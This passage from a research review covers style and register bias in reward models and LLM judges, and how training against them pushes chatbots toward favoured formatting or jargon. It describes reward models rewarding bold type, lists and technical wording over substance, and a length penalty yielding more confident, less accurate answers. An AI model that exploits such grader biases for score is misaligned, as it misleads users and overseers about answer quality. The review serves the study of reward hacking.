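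Removing the reference answer did the least harm when the judge could work out the answer itself. Scores for a mathematics question separated good answers from bad ones as well as before, while scores for questions that depended on the reference answer lost about two thirds of their spread. This may explain the results of *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, where slang lowered the marks for essays much more than for mathematics. That paper's judges had no reference answers, only a scale that described each mark in general terms. They could check the algebra themselves, but an essay has no correct answer to check, which leaves more room for style to affect the mark.

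Essays therefore need criteria most, but longer criteria may not be better. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), judges that scored several traits of an essay generally did better with short keywords than with detailed guidelines, perhaps because long instructions give a model too much to balance. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that detailed rubrics help on reasoning tasks but hurt on coding tasks when they include irrelevant criteria. It also cites evidence that judges favour answers from their own model family even when the criteria are objective.

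None of these studies scored casual and formal versions of the same answers with both a broad rubric and narrow criteria. The slang penalty and the score gaps between first languages in Gayed's TOEFL essays both came from graders that gave one overall mark, so it's unknown whether narrower criteria would have reduced either.

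## Where score gaps come from and how training enlarges them

A grader's preference for bold type or against slang comes from the data and methods used to build it, though no developer intends it. A chatbot trained to raise its score can end up writing in the favoured style nearly all the time, even when the gap is only half a point, which may look harmless in a test.

### Style and quality in preference data

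If the answers people choose tend to have a certain style, a reward model can learn to score the style. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in four preference datasets. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, 39 percent of the winning answers contained a list, compared with 32 percent of the losing ones. GPT-4's choices in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers, showed a larger gap, in bold type, which appeared in 43 percent of the answers it preferred and 17 percent of the others.

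The winning answers were also longer, which leaves more room for lists, so these counts don't show that anyone voted for the formatting. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that style can bias votes and is hard to separate from what users really want. Raters may also take style as a sign of quality. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) suggests that people tend to believe confident statements and that complex language makes a writer seem knowledgeable. The Skywork training data had only a slight imbalance in jargon.

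Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn such imbalances by removing one feature at a time from existing answers, with 200 pairs per feature. The table compares two models' choices on those pairs with the models' training data.

| Feature | FsfairX's data: in preferred / rejected answers | FsfairX picks version with it | Zephyr's data: in preferred / rejected answers | Zephyr picks version with it |
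|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.4% / 1.7% | 95.5% | 3.2% / 2.6% | 37.5% |
| List | 15.0% / 10.8% | 68.5% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 50% |
| Emoji | 0.5% / 0.6% | 15% | 1.1% / 1.0% | 26.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.4% / 15.9% | 28.5% | 22.5% / 24.0% | 72% |
| Link | 2.2% / 1.9% | 64.5% | 3.2% / 2.3% | 58% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.6% / 5.2% | 59.5% | 10.9% / 11.7% | 21% |

FsfairX favours the four features that are more common in the preferred answers in its training data and disfavours the two that are more common in the rejected ones. But the size of the imbalance is a poor guide to the strength of the preference. Bold and lists are each about 1.4 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones, yet FsfairX favours bold far more strongly than lists.

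Zephyr matches its data only on links and affirmative tone, although Zhang and colleagues describe both Zephyr and FsfairX as consistent with their data. Zephyr favours exclamation marks, which were slightly more common in rejected answers, and shows no preference for lists, which had the largest imbalance. It learned its preferences by a different method from FsfairX, which may partly explain the mismatch.

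A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the data cause the preference. The researchers took up to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences labelled by GPT-4, deleted every pair that contained bold type or lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained other models after adding a few pairs in which the answers differed only in format and the formatted one won.

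| Share of format pairs added | Picks bold version | Picks list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

An addition of 0.14 percent, at most about 100 pairs, was enough to create a clear preference for lists. So few were needed partly because the deletion had removed every counterexample. In ordinary data, the losing answer contains a list in thousands of pairs, so 100 extra pairs would probably matter less.

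More preference data can also weaken a stylistic preference. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) compared an open reward model before and after training on 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added when the others stayed the same. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, while the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. So the model's preference for eloquence predated this training and came from either three earlier training datasets or the underlying language model. The regression can't rule out that eloquent answers were also better in ways the labels missed.

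Revel and colleagues also had a language model change the tone of 1 percent of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 percent. Of the features they checked, only how positive the text sounded had a significant effect.

### Familiar wording

Language models write many of the answers in preference data, so a reward model could learn to favour text that resembles a particular model's output. Fein and colleagues call this model-style reward sensitivity. They measure it by first working out how probable an answer y to a prompt x is under a language model m:

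s_m(x, y) = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y)

Dividing by the answer's length in bytes makes long and short answers comparable. But plain, common text is probable under almost any model, so the next step subtracts the median value for the other models in a panel:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(x, y) − median of s_p(x, y) over the other models p

If an answer has a value of −0.6 under one model and the median for the others is −0.7, the difference is +0.1, and the answer is relatively typical of that model. The sensitivity is the rank correlation between this difference and the reward model's score.

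Fein and colleagues used a panel of ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and 4,800 answers from 24 language models. For each of five reward models, the average absolute correlation between style and score was between 0.08 and 0.12. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, so a reward model can favour one model's style and penalise another's. Squaring these correlations suggests that style is associated with roughly 1 percent of the variation in score ranks on average, and 4 to 16 percent in those stronger cases.

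Even these modest correlations may partly reflect differences in quality rather than style, because the answers aren't equivalent pairs and a model with a distinctive style may also write better or worse answers than others. The correlations also pool scores from 2,400 prompts, although a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores for different prompts have no common zero. Comparing answers within each prompt would fix the pooling problem but wouldn't control for quality.

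LLM judges might favour familiar text for a related reason. Training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes its writing more predictable, and the same training might teach it to reward predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters. They used the versions that the developers had released after each stage of training. Each version wrote short stories and compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The analysis fitted the equation

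p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

where p is the probability that the judge picks a given story, and surprise is how improbable the story's words are on average to a language model reading them. A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story.

When the question was which story was better, b moved from −0.057 to −0.069 over OLMo-2's training and from +0.024 to +0.076 over Zephyr's. The OLMo-2 change is tiny, and the Zephyr change is in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. Ten story prompts are too few to rule out a shift of about 5 percentage points towards predictable stories on the pairs that differed most. Each pair also compared stories from two training stages, so a preference for unpredictable writing would be hard to distinguish from a preference for the later stage's stories.

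When asked which story was more creative, trained judges in both families did favour longer stories more strongly than the base models. One version of Zephyr chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87 percent of the time, apparently treating "creative" as "unusual".

Familiarity is therefore a plausible cause of some score gaps, but the direct evidence for it is weak. This explanation also fits poorly with Zhou, Resck and colleagues' finding that graders tend to give higher scores in languages that are rarer in their training data.

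### Reliance on particular words

Most reward models have a separate scoring head, a small final component that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare these explicit reward models with implicit ones, which have no such component. An implicit reward model is a language model whose own probabilities serve as the score:

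r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a fixed constant. An answer scores well if training has made it more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method for training a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model, produces this kind of score. Zephyr's scores in the format test were calculated this way.

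The two kinds can start from the same language model and learn from the same data with the same objective, but they generalise differently. Suppose one training step uses a winning and a losing answer. If the internal representations stay fixed, the explicit score of some other answer changes by

Δr = ηg × ⟨h(other), h(winner) − h(loser)⟩

where h is the representation of an answer together with its prompt, the angle brackets measure how well two representations line up, and ηg is a positive step size. Paraphrases tend to have similar representations. If "exercise lowers blood pressure" wins a comparison, the score of "exercise reduces blood pressure" should therefore rise too.

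Training changes the implicit score by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. The probabilities of all tokens that could follow "exercise" must add up to 1, so making "lowers" more probable makes alternatives such as "reduces" less probable. Razin and colleagues show that the terms in the update can turn negative when the tokens differ, especially when each is a likely substitute for the other. As a result, training on a winning answer can lower the score of its paraphrase.

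In a small experiment, researchers wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model were perfect on the original replies. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only 2 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the implicit models almost always preferred disagreement in the new wording.

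The difference is smaller with realistic data. The next table gives average accuracy for six language models trained both ways on UltraFeedback.

| Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models are more accurate on reworded answers, but they lose more accuracy from the rewording. Under the flip formula from the paraphrase tests, a = 0.752 and a loss of 8.7 points imply that about 17 percent of the explicit models' verdicts flipped, compared with about 15 percent for the implicit models. By that measure, the two are about equally sensitive to rewording, and the implicit models are worse at judging chat answers in any wording.

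The evidence from mathematics looks much stronger. Explicit reward models scored 98.8 percent on RewardBench's mathematics items, while implicit reward models trained on the same solutions scored 51.5 percent. But Wu and colleagues found that the right answer in those items can be identified by its layout, which may have helped the explicit models.

Razin and colleagues also rule out the competing explanation that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model reached 99.3 percent accuracy even though it could not produce a single correct route.

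The main risk for register is in DPO. If the preferred answers to medical questions in the training data use technical terms, the trained model may learn to favour those exact terms without learning to favour the same claims in plain words. Tokenization is a separate issue, and in Elle's tests it did not explain models' difficulty with dialect.

### Bias inside a judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu and colleagues looked for bias in the hidden states of three LLM judges with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer of a network produces as it reads. They compared an answer's hidden state with and without a surface cue, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, each kind of cue shifted the hidden state mainly along three to five directions, and the directions differed from cue to cue.

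The researchers changed the hidden states directly to test whether these shifts affect the marks. Adding a cue's main direction to an unaltered answer's hidden state lowered the mark as if the cue were there. Subtracting it from an altered answer's hidden state brought the mark back close to normal. A random direction of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, and another cue's direction had an effect in between. So the judge doesn't seem to have one general "bad answer" direction that every cue activates.

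The directions also helped predict unfair marks on three benchmarks that were not used to find them. A predictor that used the directions reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. An AUC of 0.82 means that, given one answer that loses marks because of the cue and one that doesn't, the predictor correctly picks the one that loses marks 82 percent of the time.

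This explains how a bias works inside a judge, but not which stage of training produced it. The evidence is also weaker for register than for cruder cues. Adding scholarly terms raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by only about 0.17 points out of 10, and the tests that changed hidden states used three unfavourable cues. Fein and colleagues list model-style sensitivity among the biases that no single direction captures well, so some reactions to style may be harder to locate.

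### How optimisation multiplies a gap

Developers often train a chatbot to score highly with a reward model while limiting how far it moves from the model it started as. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer y and π₀(y) is the starting model's probability. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved, and β sets the cost of moving. (This β plays the same role as the one in DPO.)

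*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a Lagrange multiplier λ enters. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Now take two equivalent answers, one technical and one plain, and let the technical one score higher by d. Dividing one probability by the other removes the constant:

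π(technical) / π(plain) = [π₀(technical) / π₀(plain)] × exp(d / β)

Training with a score gap of d multiplies the odds of the technical wording over the other by exp(d/β). If d = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. A chatbot that started out using the two wordings equally often would end up using the technical one 88 percent of the time.

| β | Odds multiply by | Technical share, starting from 50% | Technical share, starting from 10% |
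|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 62% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99% | 94% |

Only the ratio d/β matters, so whether a β of 0.1 is strict or lenient depends on the scale of the scores. As with best-of-n, adding the same amount to every answer's score for a prompt changes nothing.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that as the KL penalty's weight β shrinks, even a tiny advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a single kind of output, and that the KL term only counteracts this.

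Real training can narrow a model's range of styles even further than the formula predicts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a model built to solve database queries in five styles. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, most of its 32 attempts at each question were in one style. If the styles were equally accurate, d would be zero and the formula would leave their shares unchanged. Perhaps one style was slightly more accurate, or a chance lead grew during training.

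The KL term does little to prevent this kind of collapse. Going from five equally common styles to one adds only log 5, or about 1.6, to the divergence. Swapping the two models in the divergence makes the penalty for abandoning a style very large, and the model in the experiment then kept much more of its variety.

Best-of-n has a similar effect without any training. If 16 sampled answers are equally good and each has a 50 percent chance of being technical, any score advantage for technical wording means a technical answer is selected unless all 16 are plain. Answers usually differ in quality too. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point and technical wording adds 0.5 points, the technical share of selected answers rises from 50 percent to 57 percent when n is 2, 71 percent when n is 16 and 77 percent when n is 64.

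Selection can also only choose among the answers a model samples. If 1 answer in 1,000 is in slang, best-of-16, which keeps the highest-scoring of 16 samples, can raise that share to at most about 1.6 percent, because only that share of sets contains a slang answer. Current reward models also favor or penalize some features only weakly. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts, the absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt averaged only 0.10 across five reward models.

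### From a biased reward model to a biased chatbot

Zhang and colleagues tested how their planted preferences affected a chatbot trained with them. They used one reward model trained on the purged data and three trained with extra pairs favouring bold, lists or both. The extra pairs for each feature made up at most 1.4 percent of the data. For each of 59,000 prompts, the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers. The reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO then trained the chatbot on those pairs. All four chatbots used more bold type and lists than before, but the size of the increase depended on the planted preferences. For example, the reward model with extra bold pairs produced a stronger shift towards bold.

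The chatbot trained with the purged reward model also used more lists, although that reward model picked the list version only 51 percent of the time when nothing else differed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples isn't enough to prevent the problem. Another possibility is that answers with lists also had something else the reward model favoured, such as thoroughness. A chatbot could then pick up a style even if its reward model has no preference for it.

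The chatbot used more bold type and lists when it kept generating new answers for the reward model to score during training. Zhang and colleagues found this with two online methods, PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and DPO in three rounds, which they compared with DPO on a single batch of answers. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B that used less formatting. After one round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts, the chatbot was about as biased as the single-batch version was after 60,000. Each new round starts with answers that contain more of the favoured format, and the reward model then selects among those.

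Formatting is unusually easy to exploit because a model can add bullet points without knowing more about the subject. A casual or technical register takes many coordinated changes, so it might spread more slowly. The odds formula still applies to register, since it depends only on the score gap and β.

### Register before and after instruction tuning

If reward models do push chatbots towards one register, chatbots should write differently from their base models. Milička and colleagues found that they often do. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style most closely, continuing texts about as consistently as their human authors did. The tuned version did much worse on some texts. Its continuations of these all had nearly the same, very informational score on Biber's main scale, around −30, regardless of how the texts began.

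Another of Biber's scales runs from explicit reference to reference that depends on the situation, as with words such as "here" and "yesterday". Most models moved clearly towards the explicit end. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, did well. The chat and text-completion versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed mainly in fiction and were about the same in news and academic prose.

These comparisons can't isolate the reward model as the cause, because the models also received different prompts. Base models continued the human text without an instruction, but tuned models needed one. A change of prompt alone can shift style substantially, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo when Milička and colleagues replaced a short instruction with ChatGPT's long standard one.

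The first stage of instruction tuning, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers and usually involves no reward model. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable stories from OLMo-2 and Zephyr were after each stage, scoring each model's stories with a model from the other family. Fine-tuning reduced the surprise per token by 9 percent for OLMo-2 and 25 percent for Zephyr. The figures changed little after preference training with DPO, to 7 and 24 percent below the base model. Imitation alone therefore produced nearly all of this change, though predictability isn't the same as register and short stories are a narrow sample. A reward model could still be an indirect cause, if the example answers came from chatbots trained with an earlier one.

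## Which differences a grader should ignore

A developer who finds that a reward model gives higher scores to technical answers could train it to stop doing so. Whether this would improve the model depends on whether register should affect the score.

### The case for ignoring register

Register is irrelevant to a grader that checks facts, algebra or code. The claim that exercise lowers blood pressure is equally true in slang and in the language of a medical journal, and any score gap between equivalent answers is an error.

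Penalizing register can also be unfair, because graders mark people's work and not everyone can switch register at will. Two LLM judges marked down essays written in slang even when told to judge only the content. If the marking scheme also has a category for language, a student with good arguments and informal English loses marks for the English under both content and language.

A chatbot can learn to sound like a medical specialist without learning any medicine, so if a grader rewards register, training can raise the score without improving the answers.

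Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, put this view formally. They divide the attributes of an answer into those that cause its quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which merely tend to accompany quality in the training data. The true reward is then

R*(Q, A) = f(Q, C(A))

where Q is the question, A the answer and C(A) its causal attributes. They assume that this relationship would stay the same if different people labelled the data, whereas the correlations with spurious attributes might not.

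### The case for counting it

The formula includes the question, so whether an attribute matters can depend on the user's request. For example, a grader should ignore whether an answer uses a numbered list unless the user asked for one. Likewise, a child, a cardiologist and a court need different wording, and an accurate answer fails if its reader can't follow it. Nieth and colleagues warn that a text that doesn't fit its register may not achieve its communicative purpose.

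Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious only if it adds no information about true quality beyond the prompt and the answer's other features. Under that definition, register is not spurious over any realistic mix of prompts, because some prompts ask for a particular register.

The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgement "basic" if it should hold in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that many, perhaps most, choices between two answers are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. Annotators who don't know who is asking have to assume some reader, which may help explain why they agree on only about 65 percent of such choices. The reward model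 then learns these unstated assumptions.

Some grading schemes explicitly account for the audience. For example, *ClinAlign* (2026) sorts its principles for medical answers partly by whether the user is a layperson or a professional.

In creative writing, style is a large part of what readers value, and a grader that ignored it completely could judge only the ideas and the plot. *Beyond Correctness* tested standard reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts that didn't differ in grammar, factual accuracy or length. The models picked the text that people preferred only 52.7 percent of the time.

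Full invariance therefore suits a grader that checks correctness, but not one that decides which answer to give a particular person.

### Three targets

Let T be a rewrite that changes an answer's register but keeps its claims, and let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. "Ignoring register" could mean any of the following.

| Target | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal scores | r(x, T(y)) = r(x, y) for every prompt |
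| Equal rankings | If r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂), then r(x, T(y₁)) > r(x, T(y₂)) |
| Conditional invariance | r(x, T(y)) = r(x, y) if the prompt leaves register open; otherwise the version in the requested register scores higher |

Wu and colleagues mainly test the equal-rankings target, though they also allow the rewrite to change the prompt.

Three invented graders show how the targets differ. Each scores the plain answer about exercise and a technical version with the same claims: "Yes. Regular physical exercise, such as brisk walking, reduces arterial blood pressure. Continued adherence is necessary, because the effect attenuates after cessation." They score both versions first for the question alone, then with "explain it to a ten-year-old" added. All three score a false answer (that exercise makes no difference) 0.8 points lower than a true answer in the same register.

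| Grader | Bare question: plain | Bare question: technical | Ten-year-old: plain | Ten-year-old: technical | Targets met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Equal scores, equal rankings |
| Bonus for jargon | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Equal rankings |
| Fit to the reader | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Equal rankings, conditional invariance |

If the question doesn't say who is asking, a grader that must always score the two answers equally agrees with one that follows conditional invariance. If a ten-year-old is asking, the equal-scores rule still requires a tie, so best-of-n sampling would be no more likely to pick the plain answer than the one that says "attenuates after cessation". Conditional invariance requires the plain answer to score higher in that case.

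The grader with a bonus for jargon meets the equal-rankings target even though it scores the false technical answer (2.2) above the true plain one (2.0). The target only restricts comparisons within one register, but best-of-n often compares answers across registers. A flat penalty for dialect would also meet the target, even if it made a reward model prefer mainstream English replies to every prompt, as all 17 models did in the mirroring test.

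Conditional invariance doesn't limit how much fit can count. If the third of the graders took off 1 point for poor fit instead of 0.5, the true technical answer would score 1.0 for the ten-year-old, while the false plain answer would score 1.2. A sensible version needs an extra rule that fit can't outweigh a factual error. Fit also depends on more than wording. A good answer for a ten-year-old would probably explain what blood pressure is, which neither answer does.

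### What a prompt leaves open

Few prompts leave register completely open. Someone who asks whether exercise lowers blood pressure is probably not a cardiologist. Pitis and colleagues treat the value of an answer as an average over the contexts that the prompt might have come from:

u(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) u((x, z), y)

Here z is a context, such as "the user is a clinician", and p(z | x) is its probability given the prompt. Suppose 80 percent of the people who ask are lay readers, for whom the plain answer is better by 1 point, and 20 percent are clinicians, for whom the technical answer is better by 2 points. On average the plain answer is better by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. An ideal grader would therefore score the plain answer higher, not equal, even when the prompt doesn't say who is asking.

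That is a real objection to conditional invariance, but nobody knows these probabilities well, and a grader's guess about who is asking could rest on a stereotype. When the guess is poor, scoring the answers equally seems a reasonable default.

Training on people's choices doesn't compute this average either. Suppose the technical answer is better for clinicians by 5 points, perhaps because a vague term could lead to a wrong dose. The average then favours the technical answer by 0.2 points. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators drawn from the same mix of readers would choose the plain answer 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.007 ≈ 59 percent of the time, so a reward model would learn to favour it. Pitis and colleagues cite a proof that standard training combines hidden contexts roughly as an election does, and warn that this may serve some groups badly.

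### Human preference as the standard

Researchers can ask readers what they prefer instead of guessing what they need, and count a score gap as bias only if the readers don't share the grader's preference. Soumik uses this definition and counts four judges' preference for markdown as bias, but not GPT-4o's, which was close to the human readers' preference.

This standard can distinguish a grading fault from a legitimate preference for clarity. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, models preferred answers with lists 89.5 percent of the time, but people usually preferred them too, and reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15 percent of pairs. For jargon, they disagreed more than half the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar comparison using SciArena, a collection of votes on answers to scientific questions. Length influenced every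 LLM judge's choices there, while people showed no reliable preference for longer or shorter answers.

But raters have biases too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, language models wrote answers in assertive, cautious, complex and simple styles. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The crowdworkers missed more errors when an answer was assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

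Ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. The correlation with complexity may be partly justified, since the complex answers did contain fewer errors. But a grader that matched these raters perfectly would probably reward an answer for sounding sure. Votes can also depend on things outside the text. *compar:IA* warns that people may think a faster answer is more reliable, and that some may vote without reading both answers.

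*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites evidence that majority votes can erase real differences between annotators. If 70 percent of raters want plain wording in every pair, the majority label is always "plain", and the preference of the other 30 percent disappears from the data. People are much better at judging which wording they find clear than which answer is true, so it makes sense to ask the intended readers about clarity and have someone else check the facts.

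### Do graders follow the reader's request?

*RMGAP* tests whether graders adjust to what different readers want. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a prompt to suit each answer, without naming the answer's style. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt comes from someone drafting legal documents who needs a precise definition, and another from someone who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop.

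Each answer is the right choice for one prompt and the wrong choice for the other three, so a grader gains nothing by always preferring the same style. A grader that met the equal-scores target would do worst, because the benchmark counts ties as errors. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, and consistency is the share of cases in which the grader ranks the four answers the same way for all three wordings. The last two rows of the table are calculated values, included for comparison.

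| Grader | Right in pairs | Right out of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking four answers together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Two models trained with DPO | 54–55% | 30–31% | 56–59% |
| Same ranking for every prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

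The best of the 24 graders picked the most suitable answer about half the time, twice the chance rate. So graders do respond to the request, but not reliably. The highest consistency was about 60 percent, but consistency is of little use without accuracy. The two DPO models were about as consistent as the leading reward model but barely better than chance at picking the most suitable answer, which would be expected if their rankings depended mostly on the answers and little on the prompt.

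The scoring method may explain some of the low scores. Marks from 1 to 10 produce many ties, which may be why Llama-3.1-8B was right in only 30 percent of pairs when it graded this way.

It's also unclear what a perfect score would mean. People inspected a fifth of the items, but there is no human accuracy figure to compare with the graders'. The answers aren't equivalent, since the tersest answers averaged 528 tokens and the wordiest 1,117. Every prompt favours one style, so the benchmark can't show whether graders treat styles equally when a prompt leaves the choice open.

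Ghate and colleagues described the user directly to the graders, with about 200 statements about values and four about style. The best grader chose the right answer about 75 percent of the time, compared with more than 99 percent when the description included only the relevant preferences. The 99 percent figure is high partly because of how they filtered the conversations. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, all six graders chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. So a grader can also give too much weight to a reader's taste in style.

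### When a correction goes too far

Developers have tried for years to stop reward models from favouring long answers, and some newer models now favour short ones. Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then expanded the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is the original or the expanded version.

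The older DeBERTa model chose the correct solution much more often when it was long, but did no better than chance when the lengths were similar. Several newer models, whose training data had been curated to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a verbose correct one. A small model expanded the solutions, so some long versions may contain added mistakes, but the wrong solutions were wrong by construction.

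Fein and colleagues require only that wordiness by itself not make a wrong answer win, so scores can depend on length in other cases. The same minimum would suit register, because a grader could still prefer the plainer of two correct answers for a child.

An overall correlation can hide this kind of overcorrection. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is one of the models that penalised long solutions, yet its scores on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, had a correlation of +0.27 with length. A developer who saw only that figure might add a further length penalty and make the overcorrection worse.

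Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model to train a small chatbot and subtracted points for every token. The answers became shorter, but they also sounded more confident and were less accurate on open trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Dropping hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer, though the experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause.

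## Methods for making graders invariant

Developers can retrain a grader, edit it after training, or change the answers before grading. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on length, layout and paraphrase. They have done little testing on register apart from jargon, so much of what follows about register is inferred from how each method works.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues started from HelpSteer2, a collection of rated answers to open-ended prompts. Llama-3-70B paraphrased every answer y into a second version y′, and they trained a reward model to minimise

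(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, y′))²

Here s is the rating of the original answer. The first term penalises a wrong score, and the second penalises any gap between the two versions. The weight of the second term, α, is 10.

For comparison, they also used the paraphrases simply as extra training answers with the same rating, a method called data augmentation:

(RM(x, y) − s)² + (RM(x, y′) − s)²

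Both losses are zero when both versions score exactly s, so it isn't obvious why one should work better. If m is the average of the two scores and d is their difference, the second loss, plain augmentation, equals 2(m − s)² + d²/2. It therefore penalises the gap between the scores, but with only a quarter of the weight it gives to an error in the average. The first loss, which is regularised, gives the gap ten times the weight of the rating error. If an answer rated 4 scores 4.2 and its paraphrase scores 3.0, the augmentation loss is 1.04, while the regularised loss is 14.44, nearly all of it from the gap.

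The table gives results for the four parts of RewardBench. Each cell lists standard training, then augmentation, then regularisation.

| Part | Accuracy on original items (%) | Points lost after paraphrase | Points lost after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 93.0 / 90.5 | 5.0 / 3.1 / 1.4 | 15.9 / 12.7 / 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 67.5 / 66.4 | 6.6 / 6.8 / 6.4 | 17.1 / 13.3 / 8.9 |
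| Safety | 84.6 / 79.8 / 78.9 | 11.8 / 2.4 / 3.9 | 9.1 / 7.4 / 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 85.2 / 84.9 | 4.9 / 4.9 / 5.5 | 21.9 / 19.3 / 16.6 |

Regularisation worked well against paraphrase on Chat but barely helped on Chat Hard, and on Reasoning the accuracy loss grew slightly. The paper lists mathematics and code as excluded from its paraphrase test, so it's unclear which items the Reasoning figure covers. The flip formula from the paraphrase tests makes the Chat Hard result look worse. The regularised model started from a lower accuracy there and lost almost the same amount, which implies that the share of flipped verdicts rose from about 16 to about 20 percent.

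The results in the last column are more encouraging, as regularisation reduced the damage from other changes in every part. These changes include typos, stray quotation marks and irrelevant text, none of which appeared in training. This is good evidence that training for consistency on one kind of change carries over to others. It is less clear whether it carries over to register, because the paraphrases were meant to maintain the style, so training included few formal and casual versions of the same answer.

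Regularisation lowered accuracy on the original items by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the original benchmark partly reflects overfitting. On the altered items, the regularised model was the most accurate of the three on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning. On Safety, it scored 73.1 percent on altered items, compared with 75.3 for standard training, so its greater consistency didn't make up for its lower accuracy on the original items.

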